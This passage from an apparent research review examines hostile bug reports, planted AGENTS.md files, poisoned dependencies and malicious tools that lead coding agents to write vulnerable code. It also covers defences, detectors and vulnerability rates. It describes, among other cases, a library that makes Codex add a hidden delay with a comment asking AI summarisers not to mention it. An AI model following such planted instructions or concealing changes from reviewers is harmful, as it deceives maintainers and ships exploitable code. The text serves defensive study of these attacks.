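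The attacker's use of the developers' fix is a more serious problem. Trad and colleagues did not show the fix to Gemini or to the agents, but they used it to decide where the helper should go. Someone who reports an open bug has no such fix. In SWExploit, the attack appears to depend on this choice more than on any other step. A skilled attacker could first run their own agent to find the likely fix, so not having the real one may be only a small handicap, but SWEADV doesn't measure this.

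SWEADV counts a planted helper that runs a command from an environment variable as a success, but the helper is a vulnerability only if something else in the system lets an outsider control that variable. Some ordinary software also reads commands from environment variables. Git, for instance, starts whatever text editor an environment variable names. This is a normal feature because anyone who can set the variable can usually run programs on that machine already.

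### Newer models

On the 206 issues that had succeeded against the other three models, Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 98.1% of the bugs and had an attack success rate of 85.4%. Trad and colleagues suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions so well.

The experiment can't show whether Opus 4.5 is more or less vulnerable than the other three models. Its 85.4% attack success rate is the lowest of the four, but the others have a rate of 100% because the issues were selected for having succeeded against them. Their rates would probably fall if they ran the same issues again. A fair comparison would give Opus 4.5 all 750 issues, or at least a random sample. The result does show that a strong model can still write planted code into a working repair, and often does when the issues are effective.

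None of the three studies covers the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and their ASR is hard to predict. They fix more bugs, which raises the ASR if nothing else changes, but developers may have trained them to scrutinize requests like these more closely. Running the 750 issues on them would be a simple first test.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed set of issues is better for comparing models because every model gets the same text. SWExploit gives each target its own version of each issue, so a difference between two agents may come from the agents or from the quality of the revisions.

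A fixed set of issues can be badly misleading about how well a defence works. A developer could train a model to refuse all 750 SWEADV issues, or write a filter for the kind of helper they ask for. The ASR would fall to nearly zero, but an attacker who rephrased the request might still succeed. To rule that out, the tester has to let the attacker observe the defence and revise the issues in response. A sensible evaluation would use both kinds of attack, the fixed set to track changes between models and the adaptive attack to get a better idea of the worst case.

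### Why the reruns disagree

Two of the teams also reran an attack from one of the other papers, and in each case it did much worse than their own.

When Chen and colleagues reran FCV-Attack, it produced vulnerabilities in 0% to 5% of the Claude models' passing patches. Claude 4.0 Sonnet appears in both papers, in the same two scaffolds, so the results are easy to compare.

| Share of Claude 4.0 Sonnet's passing patches with the vulnerability | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent |
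|---|---|---|
| Logging, original paper | 67.6% | 61.5% |
| Code injection, original paper | 0% | 1.6% |
| Command injection, rerun by Chen and colleagues | 0% | 0% |

The rerun and the original paper mostly agree when we compare similar weaknesses. The rerun used command injection, where the program runs a user's text as a system command. This is much closer to code injection than to logging, and the original paper also found almost no success with code injection on this model. The oracles also differ, because the LLM judge could count a single log line, while the rerun required a function that the static analyser flags and that other code calls. Chen and colleagues say the other attacks they tested mostly produced functions that nothing called.

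The choice of model also mattered. Fixed advice did not produce command injection on Claude, but on two Gemini models, which Peng and colleagues did not test, the rerun found the vulnerability in 11% to 20% of passing patches. The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash are each based on only about 30 passing patches, while those for Gemini 2.5 Pro are based on more.

The second rerun is harder to interpret because at least three things changed from the original experiment. Trad and colleagues tried SWExploit on 100 tasks with five weaknesses each, and its attack success rate was 18.8% on GPT-5-Mini, 23.2% on MiniMax-M2.5 and 26.4% on DeepSeek-R. In the original paper, 69% to 83% of all patches contained the vulnerability.

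The rerun used mostly different issues because Chen and colleagues had released their hostile issues for command injection only. Trad and colleagues rebuilt the other four-fifths of the set by combining the same bugs with new instructions for each weakness, without any rounds of revision. The original attack revised its issues against Claude and Gemini models, whereas Trad and colleagues gave fixed texts to three models that had played no part in the revision. Their oracle was also stricter because it required a connection between the planted code and the code the agent repaired. The Django patch with the helper in two leftover scripts would therefore count as a success in the original experiment but not in the rerun.

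Losing the revisions probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because SWExploit's first versions still got the vulnerability into 53% of patches in the original study. The reconstruction and the stricter oracle are more likely explanations, but no experiment separates their effects.

About 5% of the rerun's patches failed the tests, so we'd expect roughly 18 of the 342 vulnerable patches to fail as well, but none did. The failures may have been concentrated on a few bugs where the attack never worked, or the choice of tasks or the way the researchers counted may have removed vulnerable patches that failed. The 100 tasks were unusual, since the agents fixed about 95% of them, while the best agent in the original paper fixed 53% of the full benchmark. Newer models explain some of that difference, but requiring each task to have enough released material may also have favoured easy bugs.

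Two of the researchers behind SWEADV also worked on SWExploit, so a simple misunderstanding of the method is unlikely. But in both reruns, the researchers comparing the attacks had built one of them and also chose the tasks, models and oracle. An independent team should run all three attacks with the same weaknesses, models and trigger tests before anyone ranks them. For now, the papers support the narrower conclusion that generic advice is often enough to make an agent add careless logging, but getting it to add code that runs commands usually takes an issue written for the particular bug.

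### Did the agent just do as it was told?

A sceptic might say that these agents did their job, because they supplied the logging or helper function that someone asked for. This objection has some force, since on SWE-bench the issue is the specification. An agent that ignored a requirement because it came late in the issue, or looked unrelated at first, would fail many legitimate tasks.

Filing an issue doesn't give someone authority over the project. A maintainer who starts an agent wants it to fix the reported bug and hasn't approved everything else in the report. A human contractor who found an unrelated request at the end of a bug report would probably ask the maintainer before acting on it.

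This reply is stronger against the whole system than against the model. In the runs that Peng and colleagues print, the scaffold puts the issue in the user's message, with an instruction to make the changes needed to meet the issue's requirements. The model can't distinguish which sentences come from someone the maintainer trusts. If a stranger's request is given a user's authority, whoever designed the scaffold is largely at fault.

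A vulnerable patch is harder to excuse when the issue contains false evidence, because the agent could have checked that evidence. SWExploit's issues make false claims about how the program behaves, unlike a request for more logging, which can be unwise but not false. If the agent ran the original program in the reported way, the invented error would not appear. An engineer who added a command-running helper without noticing this would have done a poor job, whoever had asked for it.

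Checking that a person is authorized to direct the agent isn't a complete defense, because this kind of attack doesn't need a hostile author. On their project page, Peng and colleagues describe a well-meaning developer who copies bad advice from an outside source into an issue. That developer may have every right to direct the agent, but the patch will be just as vulnerable. So the agent should warn the maintainer about dangerous code even when the request comes from someone with full authority.

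Two controls would help to settle how much of the ASR is plain obedience. In one, the stranger's issue would contain an unrelated, harmless request. In the other, a verified maintainer would make the dangerous request. An agent that carries out all these requests equally often is following whatever text it receives, while an agent that does the harmless job but questions the dangerous request is using some judgement about security. None of the three studies includes these controls, although Claude Sonnet 4's results in FCV-Attack are a hint that it doesn't obey everything.

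The scoring would also have to change, because all three studies score only the patch. An agent that adds the requested logging and warns the maintainer about it in the pull request gets the same score as one that adds it without a warning, even though the warning gives the maintainer a chance to reject the change.

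## How does the repository around the bug change the result?

The hostile-issue experiments changed only the text of the issue. A tester can also keep the task the same and change what surrounds it, such as neighbouring code, the project's instruction files or its dependencies. Agents write much less secure code when similar code nearby is insecure, and they can obey instructions that an attacker has planted in the project's files.

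### Building a pair of repositories

To measure the effect of the surroundings, a tester needs two copies of a project that differ in one respect only.

1. The tester picks one commit, a saved state of the repository from before the fix, and removes the later history so that the agent can't look up the fix there.
2. They install an exact version of every dependency, a practice called pinning. Otherwise, a new release of some library could change the test results between runs.
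3. They put the files and tools in a container and start every run from a fresh copy, so that nothing carries over from earlier runs.
4. They cut off the network, or allow only the connection to the model.
5. They copy the repository and change only the material under test. For the report server, the older image function might check the folder in one copy and skip the check in the other.
6. They confirm that this change hasn't altered the task itself.

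For their C/C++ tasks, Sun and colleagues built each of a project's two copies twice, once with the old vulnerable code in the place where the agent would write its code and once with the developers' fix. They ran all four builds on an input known to crash the vulnerable version. The vulnerable code crashed in both copies and the fixed code in neither, so the edits elsewhere in the project had not removed the flaw or opened another route to it.

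GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the project's original source code in half of its runs on these tasks, while the other four agents did so in at most 3.5% of theirs. Every attempt failed because the containers had no network access. With access, GPT-5.6 Sol could have copied the developers' code, and the experiment would have shown little about the effect of the surrounding repository.

Time limits can also affect the result. Sun and colleagues allowed 30 minutes for each C/C++ task and counted a timeout as a failure. Under this rule, a change that only slows the agent down can lower its score.

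### Why a function on its own gives a different answer

Many earlier studies of AI-written code gave the model a prompt and no repository to explore. This takes fewer resources, but it can lead to wrong conclusions about security for two reasons.

A function's safety depends on the code that calls it. A function on the report server that opens any file it receives is dangerous if requests reach it directly, but harmless if every caller has already checked that the file is in the reports folder. Someone who sees only the function can't tell whether it is safe.

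The repository also affects what the model writes. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which secure or vulnerable example functions in the prompt changed how secure the code from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, was. A patch-writing agent finds its own examples by searching the project, so a tester has to give it a project to search.

### Insecure code nearby

Sun and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, an agent wrote a small web application from a specification, in a folder beside up to five finished applications that it didn't need for the task. The 96 tasks consisted of 24 applications, each in four programming frameworks. The researchers made secure and insecure versions of every neighbouring application and checked that both worked. They graded the agent's application with functionality tests and real exploits for seven types of weakness, including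 path traversal and SQL injection.

The second experiment uses real C and C++ projects with known memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write outside the memory it has reserved. The researchers removed the code around each flaw, and the agent had to write it from a plain-language description of what it should do. The experiment has 20 pairs of tasks from five projects. Each pair uses two copies of a project, and similar code elsewhere in the project is more secure in one copy than in the other.

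In one task from OpenSC, a smart-card library, GPT-5.6 Sol had to write code that builds a file path. Another file in the project contains similar code. When that code included a bounds check, which ensures that data fits in the available memory, the model included one too. When that code had no bounds check, the model left it out, and the test input crashed the program.

The table gives the average differences in the share of runs that produced correct and secure code.

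| Comparison | Web applications (3 agents) | C/C++ projects (5 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure neighbours, compared with none | 3.4 points lower | no such comparison |
| Secure neighbours, compared with none | 4.4 points higher | no such comparison |
| Insecure code nearby, compared with secure | 7.8 points lower | 35.4 points lower |

The paper prints these differences with percent signs, but they are percentage points. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91.0% with secure code nearby to 42.0% with insecure code, which the paper reports as 49.0%, while the relative fall is 54%. The abstract also puts the 3.4 next to the 35.4, which makes the two settings look more different than they are, because the web figure comparable to 35.4 is 7.8.

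On its own, the 3.4-point difference could be chance. Each agent made 288 attempts per condition, so if the attempts were independent, the margin of error on a difference could be as large as 8 points for one agent, or 5 for all three combined. Using the same tasks in both conditions should narrow this somewhat. Two other results make chance less likely. When the researchers told agents to follow the existing style, the effect grew as the number of neighbours rose from one to five. It mostly disappeared when the neighbours' weaknesses were of types that did not apply to the new application.

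The C/C++ gap ranged from 25.0 to 49.0 points across the five agents, which is too large to be noise. But it applies only to places where the agent has an example to copy. Of 804 candidate flaws, the researchers found similar code elsewhere in the project for 253, then reviewed about 50 by hand and kept 20. Their standard for correctness was lenient. The project only had to build and survive one known input, so code that compiled but did the wrong thing could count as a success. The agents were also writing missing code instead of fixing a reported bug, so the effect on ordinary patches could be larger or smaller.

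Instructions changed the size of the effect. When the researchers told agents to follow the repository's style, as many maintainers would, the C/C++ gap widened to between 39 and 55 points. A warning about bugs in existing code, or a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol's code was secure in every run with secure code nearby, but in only 68% of runs with insecure code nearby. In the web tasks, agents that received the warning also benefited less from nearby secure code than agents told to follow the style. The warning seems to make agents rely less on all existing code, without helping them identify the insecure parts.

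The agents often identified the flaw when asked about bugs, but rarely warned about it unprompted. The researchers took C/C++ runs that had reproduced the known flaw and asked GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra whether the code they had just written contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, they cited similarly vulnerable code elsewhere in the codebase in 76.5% of cases. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in 11.8% of its vulnerable implementations and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

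Asking the agent to review its own code therefore looks like an easy way to catch some of these flaws. But the researchers tested this only on agents that had written vulnerable code, so the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms such reviews would raise on secure code.

### Rewriting the code without changing what it does

A tester can also change how a program looks without changing what it does, for example by renaming a function, negating a condition and swapping its two branches, or moving a definition further down a file. An agent that relies on understanding the code should do about as well afterwards.

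Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried four such changes on SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the issue, renamed things throughout the project, reordered definitions and rewrote the code near the bug. When they renamed things, the agent saw consistent substitute names, and a translator restored the real names in its commands. They kept a reordered or rewritten repository only if the PASS_TO_PASS tests still passed and the FAIL_TO_PASS tests still failed, so that both the old behaviour and the bug survived.

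All four changes together lowered the share of resolved tasks by 6.0 points for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 8.4 for GPT 5.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points, but that figure covers only 300 tasks that the researchers chose for strong signs of memorisation. Of the four changes, renaming lowered the share most when used alone, by 6.0 to 7.4 points. It also made agents search much more. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and arrived at the same patch.

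The researchers attribute this to models having memorised these popular projects, an advantage they lose when the names change. The new names may also be less helpful. In one example, "QuerySet" becomes "LedgerSuite", which has no obvious connection to database queries. To avoid this problem, *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark of similar rewrites for program repair, uses names that a developer might choose.

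To check that their changes didn't just make tasks harder, Chen, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes. On the older tasks, the model lost about a quarter of its successes. The same loss here would be only four or five tasks, which random variation between runs could hide, so the equal scores are weaker evidence than they look.

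Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, dealt with random variation by running fewer tasks many more times. They used 54 tasks and ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 randomly rewritten versions. Using each version only once is the most efficient choice. If a tester can afford R runs on rewritten code and makes K runs on each version, the variance of the estimated success rate is

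(Kσ² + ν) / R,

where σ² measures how much the versions differ in difficulty and ν is the average random variation between runs on the same version. For a fixed R, this is smallest when K = 1, because a run on a new version samples both kinds of variation and a repeat samples only one.

The share of resolved runs fell in 13 of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The largest fall was 6.7 points, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. Six of the falls were statistically significant, and we'd expect fewer than one by chance. No model was consistently robust. On the same SWE-bench Verified tasks, Qwen 3.6-27B's share fell by 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent and 5.5 points in another scaffold, OpenCode.

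Some of the rewrites added decoys, which are unused code containing a word from the issue, so they turn up when the agent searches for it. In one run, decoys misled Claude Opus 4.5 during its search. In another, MiniMax M2.5 saw in the commit history that the strange code was recent and restored the original files, which removed the changes being tested. The researchers limited the number of decoys because agents often restored the original files when there were too many. They also chose the rewrites at random, so an attacker who could watch the agent and pick the most confusing ones would probably do more damage.

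### Instructions planted in the project

Many projects keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md, that describes the project's conventions and structure. Agents generally treat this file as trusted, so anyone who can change it can influence every later patch. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes an attack that requires no access to the project. The attacker publishes a useful-looking instruction file online, and when a developer adopts it, their agent imports the attacker's package in place of a legitimate one.

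NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's AI red team planted the instructions through a dependency. The team wrote a small program that used a hostile library, then asked OpenAI's Codex to change the program's greeting. When the library ran during the task, it detected Codex and created an instruction file. Codex followed the file and added a five-minute delay to the program, along with a comment asking any AI system that summarised the pull request not to mention the delay.

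Codex had no internet access, so cutting off the network doesn't prevent this kind of attack. Inspecting the repository beforehand wouldn't have helped either, because the hostile file didn't exist yet. A tester has to compare the project's files before and after the run, including files outside the patch.

According to NVIDIA, OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack adds no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. This is a reasonable objection, since a malicious library can already run code wherever the program runs. But a change that the agent has written into the project's source remains after the maintainers remove the library. The agent may also have permissions that the library lacks. NVIDIA's test is a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often agents follow instructions in such files.

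Zhu and colleagues hid a hostile script among a project's files and found that the attack succeeded up to 4.5 times as often for some types of user request as for others. Requests to run the tests were a particular problem because agents treated the planted files as part of the test setup and seldom raised an alert. Vague requests lowered the success rate, but only because agents did less work and didn't reach the script. A tester who tries only one type of request could therefore get a very misleading success rate.

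Comments can mislead models even without an attacker. Sun and colleagues cite work in which models reproduced faults from code left in comments, and telling the models to ignore that code helped only partly. Attackers can also use external tools. In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) hijacked all six commercial coding agents they tested by connecting them to a hostile tool.

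Tests of instruction files also need harmless controls, because a defence that rejects every instruction would stop every attack but be useless. *Aletheia* (2026) therefore mixes attack rules with ordinary ones that people have checked, and tests whether the task needs the permissions each rule requests.

Maintainers sometimes use the same files as a defence, by listing what an agent must not do. There is little evidence on whether this works. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a one-page file of rules on four agents. An error in the run script left a technical barrier in place at three of the four boundaries tested, with and without the file, so the comparison can't show whether the rules had any effect there. In all five of its runs without the file, one agent used an access token it had found in the repository, which hints that the rules may have had some effect.

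### State passed between workflow stages

An agent on a live project is usually one stage in an automated workflow, where one stage might read the issue, another run commands and a third post the results. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security, who attacked workflows in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories in 2026.

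Meged says the weaknesses lay in how one stage trusted another. A workflow might approve a command because it only reads data, and then publish the output by default. Each decision looks reasonable alone, but together they can reveal a secret, and Anthropic's workflow did leak secrets. In Google's case, the software failed to enforce a restriction the operator had set. With OpenAI's Codex, one stage trusted files that the previous stage had left in a shared workspace.

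This account comes from an interview with the researcher, whose company works on automated security testing. But Anthropic paid him for his findings, and Google published an advisory with the highest possible severity score, so the vendors evidently took the problems seriously. The tests give no success rates, and the main harm was leaked secrets, not bad patches. But they show that testing the agent alone isn't enough, because an agent could submit a perfect patch and also leave behind a file that misdirects the next stage. Meged recommends tracing every place where a later stage with different permissions uses something the agent could have influenced.

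### Separating reading from writing

One possible defence is to divide the agent so that the part that reads untrusted text can't change anything. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tests this on SWE-bench-injected, a set of 232 SWE-bench tasks with an instruction added to each issue. The instruction tells the agent to write a secret code to a new file or to delete an existing file. Here ASR means the share of tasks in which the agent carries out the instruction, whether or not its patch passes the tests.

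In this design, one model reads the issue and the repository but can't run commands. A second model edits the repository and runs commands but isn't given the issue. At each step, the first model can send the second a hint of up to 100 characters. A detector screens the hints, and the second model is instructed to treat them only as background information.

| Design, using GPT-5.2 | Tasks solved | ASR |
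|---|---|---|
| One ordinary agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Full separation, no hints | 0% | 0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| Twin Agent, attack designed against it | 62.5% | 4.7% |

With full separation, the agent solves no tasks because the model that writes the patch isn't told what the bug is. Short hints restore the lost performance. Twin Agent's 1.3-point gain over the ordinary agent is only about three tasks, so it is fair to conclude that Twin Agent didn't measurably reduce the number of tasks solved. It cost about twice as much per task.

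For the stronger attack, Hu and colleagues used a language model to refine hostile hints, then added text to the issue that made the model reading it pass the hints on. Hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the attack succeeded in 11. When the researchers reran those 11 tasks five times each, the attack never worked. They describe the original successes as random, though random successes still help an attacker who can try again.

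The design also leaves two routes open to attackers. The first is the repository, which the writing model still reads, so hostile instruction files and comments reach it directly. The second is a well-written hostile issue whose request looks like part of fixing the bug. For example, a request to log everything a function receives would fit easily into 100 characters. Hu and colleagues did not test requests of this kind. The benchmark's attacks ask for actions unrelated to the bug, which makes them easier to detect.

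### Developers' figures for prompt injection

Some developers publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates coding from other uses. VentureBeat reports the card's main results, and *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a CoderLegion blog post and therefore a weaker source, reproduces the coding table.

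| Model | Setting | Extra safeguards | ASR, 1 attempt | ASR, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Coding | off | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, extended thinking | Coding | off | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with or without extended thinking | Coding | off | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | Graphical interface | off | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | Graphical interface | on | – | 57.1% |

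If attempts were independent, the 0.7% success rate for one attempt would grow to about 75% over 200 attempts, not 17.5%. Some of the test scenarios probably resist every attempt, while attempts succeed fairly easily in a few others.

Newer models have been tested on a benchmark that covers more than coding. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports an ASR for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's ASR within 15 attempts was 20.0%.

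The zero for Claude Opus 4.6 applies to one constrained coding environment. It is hard to compare with GPT-5.2's 97.0% on SWE-bench-injected because both the model and the position of the attack differ. SWE-bench-injected puts the hostile instruction in the issue, which the agent has been told to act on. Indirect injection usually arrives in material the agent finds while working, and developers can train a model to distrust instructions there.

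In Anthropic's coding test, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 only 0.7% of the time, but at least 23% of the hostile issues that Trad and colleagues wrote succeeded against it. A low score for prompt injection is therefore little reassurance that an agent will resist a hostile issue.

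## How often are patches vulnerable without an attacker, and what detects the flaws?

Estimates of how often an unattacked agent writes a vulnerable patch for an ordinary bug range from almost never to about 6%. Much of that variation probably comes from how the researchers looked for vulnerabilities. The rate is far higher on tasks where a human developer once made a security mistake, and most of the working code that 2026 models write for those tasks is vulnerable.

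### Ordinary bug fixes

In Peng and colleagues' clean runs, the LLM judge called 4.3% to 6.0% of four models' passing patches vulnerable in mini-SWE-agent, but only 0% to 4.1% in the other two scaffolds. Qwen3-Coder's rate was 6.0% in mini-SWE-agent, 1.5% in SWE-agent and 0% in OpenHands.

All these rates depend on a handful of patches. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 in mini-SWE-agent are consistent with four vulnerable patches out of 92, which would give a 95% interval of about 1% to 11%. In a smaller sample of Qwen3-Coder's clean runs, the rate for the logging weakness alone was 9.5%, higher than the 6.0% for all four weaknesses together in the main sample.

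Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) ran a much larger study with a stricter oracle. They had Llama 3.3 write patches for 21,294 issues from SWE-bench and its training set, and compared these with the developers' patches. Llama received each issue and the exact files that the developers had changed, rather than working as an agent. The researchers then looked for new flaws in three steps.

1. They ran three static analysers (CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit) on each changed file before and after the patch, and kept only the new warnings.
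2. They kept a file only if at least two of the analysers had raised new warnings in it.
3. One researcher read each remaining warning, assuming that an attacker could supply the function's input. He rejected the warning if the code checked that input properly, or if the file was only a test or a throwaway script.

This left 135 flaws in Llama's patches, affecting 0.6% of the issues, and 12 in the developers' patches, affecting 0.06%. One issue was a request for stronger password hashing. Django already had a method designed to slow down password guessing, but Llama wrote a new one based on SHA-256, which is fast to compute and therefore much easier to attack.

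The filtering made a big difference to the comparison. Before it, the analysers had raised 1,440 new warnings on Llama's patches and 1,398 on the developers', so a raw count would have made the two look equally safe. (The paper's counts for the individual analysers don't add up to these totals, so they are only a rough guide.)

To study agents, Sajadi and colleagues used published patches for the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench. They confirmed flaws in patches for two issues for HoneyComb, three for AutoCodeRover, four for SWE-agent and 11 for OpenHands, compared with two for the developers. GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, had flaws in its patches for three issues. Except for OpenHands, these numbers are too small to show that the systems were worse than the developers. OpenHands had 44 flaws in total, but 35 came from three issues, and its patch for one of those was more than 500,000 lines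 long.

These counts include patches that failed the tests, so they aren't directly comparable with the rates of 4.3% to 6.0% from Peng and colleagues. The four agents resolved 22% to 34% of the issues. Even if every flawed patch had passed the tests, flaws would have affected 0.4% to 1.6% of the resolved issues, still well below those rates.

Requiring two analysers to agree probably misses many real flaws. Patch B, for example, might not trigger any new warning. The rates from Sajadi and colleagues are therefore probably too low, while the LLM judge's rates may be too high because of false positives. For the agents in these two studies, a rate between a few vulnerable patches per thousand and a few per hundred seems plausible.

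Flawed patches tended to change more files. Most of Llama's flaws also occurred in patches for bug reports that lacked a code example, a description of the expected behaviour or steps to reproduce the bug. These are only correlations, and a larger patch has more places for a mistake, but a maintainer with limited time could reasonably start by reviewing patches that change many files in response to vague bug reports.

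### Tasks where developers made a mistake

Vulnerable patches are rare on ordinary bugs, so testers also build benchmarks from cases where a vulnerability is likely. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts agents in the position of a developer who was about to introduce a vulnerability. Some papers list it as SecureAgentBench.

The researchers started with 4,993 known vulnerabilities in open-source C and C++ projects, mostly memory errors. To find the commit that introduced each one, they traced the faulty lines back through the project's history and tested the commits they found with an exploit, an input that triggers the flaw. They kept a commit only if the exploit worked on it but not on the version just before it or on the later fix. After further checks, 105 tasks remained. In each task, the agent gets the version from just before the vulnerable commit and a description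 of the feature the developer was adding, with no mention of security.

The benchmark combines three oracles, in this order:

1. **Functional tests.** The project's tests must give the same results for the agent's patch as for the developer's. Any difference makes the patch incorrect.
2. **The exploit.** If the known exploit works on a correct patch, the patch is vulnerable.
3. **Static analysis.** Semgrep compares the code before and after the patch. If it finds a new weakness, the patch is "suspicious".

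A patch counts as correct and secure only if it passes all three checks. The exploit gives strong evidence, but only about the mistake the developer made. Semgrep covers other mistakes, but its evidence is weak. When the researchers read 120 of the programs it flagged, about 11% were vulnerable, 39% were risky under some conditions and 50% were fine.

The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote correct code for 46.7% of the tasks and correct, secure code for 23.8%. About half of its correct patches were therefore vulnerable or suspicious. The researchers chose tasks for which the developers' patches had vulnerabilities, so those patches would score 0% on this benchmark. The results therefore don't show that agents write less secure code than people.

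*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests 2026 models in a similar way. It takes 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages and removes the code around each one. The agent has to rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project from a description that doesn't mention security. Hidden tests then check whether the code works and whether an attack on the running program succeeds.

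Six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but their code was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of working and secure code at 25.1%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 24.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked on 89.1% of the tasks, so about 72% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

Models may reproduce some of these vulnerabilities from memory. Security experts on the team read 20 failed runs per model and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the project's original code, including its vulnerability. The rate could be lower for new code, where a model has no original flaw to copy.

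Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that was both working and secure from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained 16 to 17 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. Models can evidently write more secure code than they do by default, although most of their code was still insecure or broken with the added sentence.

Companies that sell security tools report high rates too. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, DryRun Security had three agents build two applications and found at least one vulnerability in 26 of the agents' 30 pull requests. DryRun used its own scanner, and the article doesn't mention any independent check of the findings.

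| Study | Task | How the researchers found flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sajadi and colleagues | Fixing ordinary bugs | Two static analysers and a person | 0.1% to 0.5% of issues, for four agents |
| Peng and colleagues | Fixing ordinary bugs | LLM judge | 0% to 6.0% of passing patches |
| Chen, Huang and colleagues | Adding features where a developer made a mistake | Exploit and static analyser | About half of the best agent's correct patches |
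| Wu, Ge and colleagues | Rewriting code that had a known flaw | Attacks on the running program | 72% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions |
| DryRun Security | Building two new applications | The company's own scanner | 87% of pull requests |

Only the first two rows cover the work of a patch-writing agent, and those results come from older or smaller models. The other rows cover tasks that offer a good opportunity for a security mistake, so a maintainer can't use them to predict what share of patches will be vulnerable in ordinary work.

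### How well detectors did on hostile issues

Trad and colleagues tested four language models as judges and two static analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, on the SWEADV issues, which present a request for a vulnerable helper function as routine maintenance. The analysers scanned the finished patches. The judges read the issue before the agent started, the patch and the analysers' warnings afterwards, or all three. When the judges read only the issue, a "guided" version of the prompt listed warning signs such as invented functions and hidden behaviour.

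The paper reports accuracy, the share of all cases, hostile and benign, that a detector classifies correctly. Accuracy is hard to interpret without the mix of cases, which the paper doesn't state, but the published numbers fit one mix very closely. The issue test seems to contain 750 hostile issues and the 150 originals. The patch test seems to contain the patches from successful attacks and the passing patches from clean runs.

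For GPT-5-Mini, that would be 394 vulnerable patches and 83 clean ones. Semgrep classified 234 of the 477 patches correctly, an accuracy of 49.1%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of vulnerable patches it flagged with the share of flagged patches that were vulnerable, was 55.4%. Both figures are consistent with Semgrep flagging 151 of the vulnerable patches and none of the clean ones.

The last two columns below come from the same calculation for every detector, so they are reconstructions and not figures from the paper.

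| Detector | Average accuracy | Hostile or vulnerable cases caught | Clean cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the issue, no guidance | 44.5% | 34% | 3% |
| Judge reads the issue, guided | 62.3% | 55% | 2% |
| Static analysis of the patch | 39.4% | 24% | under 1% |
| Judge reads the patch and the warnings | 55.4% | 45% | 5% |
| Judge reads the issue, the patch and the warnings | 65.9% | 58% | 2% |

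About 80% of the cases were hostile or vulnerable, so a detector that flagged everything would be useless but about 80% accurate, better than any row in the table. The judges that read patches flagged about one in 20 clean patches, while a coin toss would flag half. Trad and colleagues describe these judges as only slightly better than a coin toss, which is true of their accuracy but not of their false-positive rate.

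The mix of vulnerable and clean patches can also make a detector look worse when it is doing better. Trad and colleagues ran Semgrep on patches from both SWEADV and their rebuilt version of SWExploit, where vulnerable and clean patches were about equally common. Among GPT-5-Mini's patches, Semgrep caught about 38% of the vulnerable ones on SWEADV and 31% on the rebuilt SWExploit. Its accuracy was lower on SWEADV, at 49.1% compared with 65.3%, because far more of the patches there are vulnerable and Semgrep misses most of them.

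Accuracy also varied widely around the average from judge to judge. Given the issue, the patch and the warnings, GPT-4o was 54.6% accurate and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 75.8% accurate. By the same reconstruction, Claude caught about 70% of the vulnerable patches and wrongly flagged about 3% of the clean ones. A maintainer would choose the best judge available, so the 65.9% average understates the accuracy they would get. But an attacker who adapted the issues to Claude would probably get more vulnerable patches past it.

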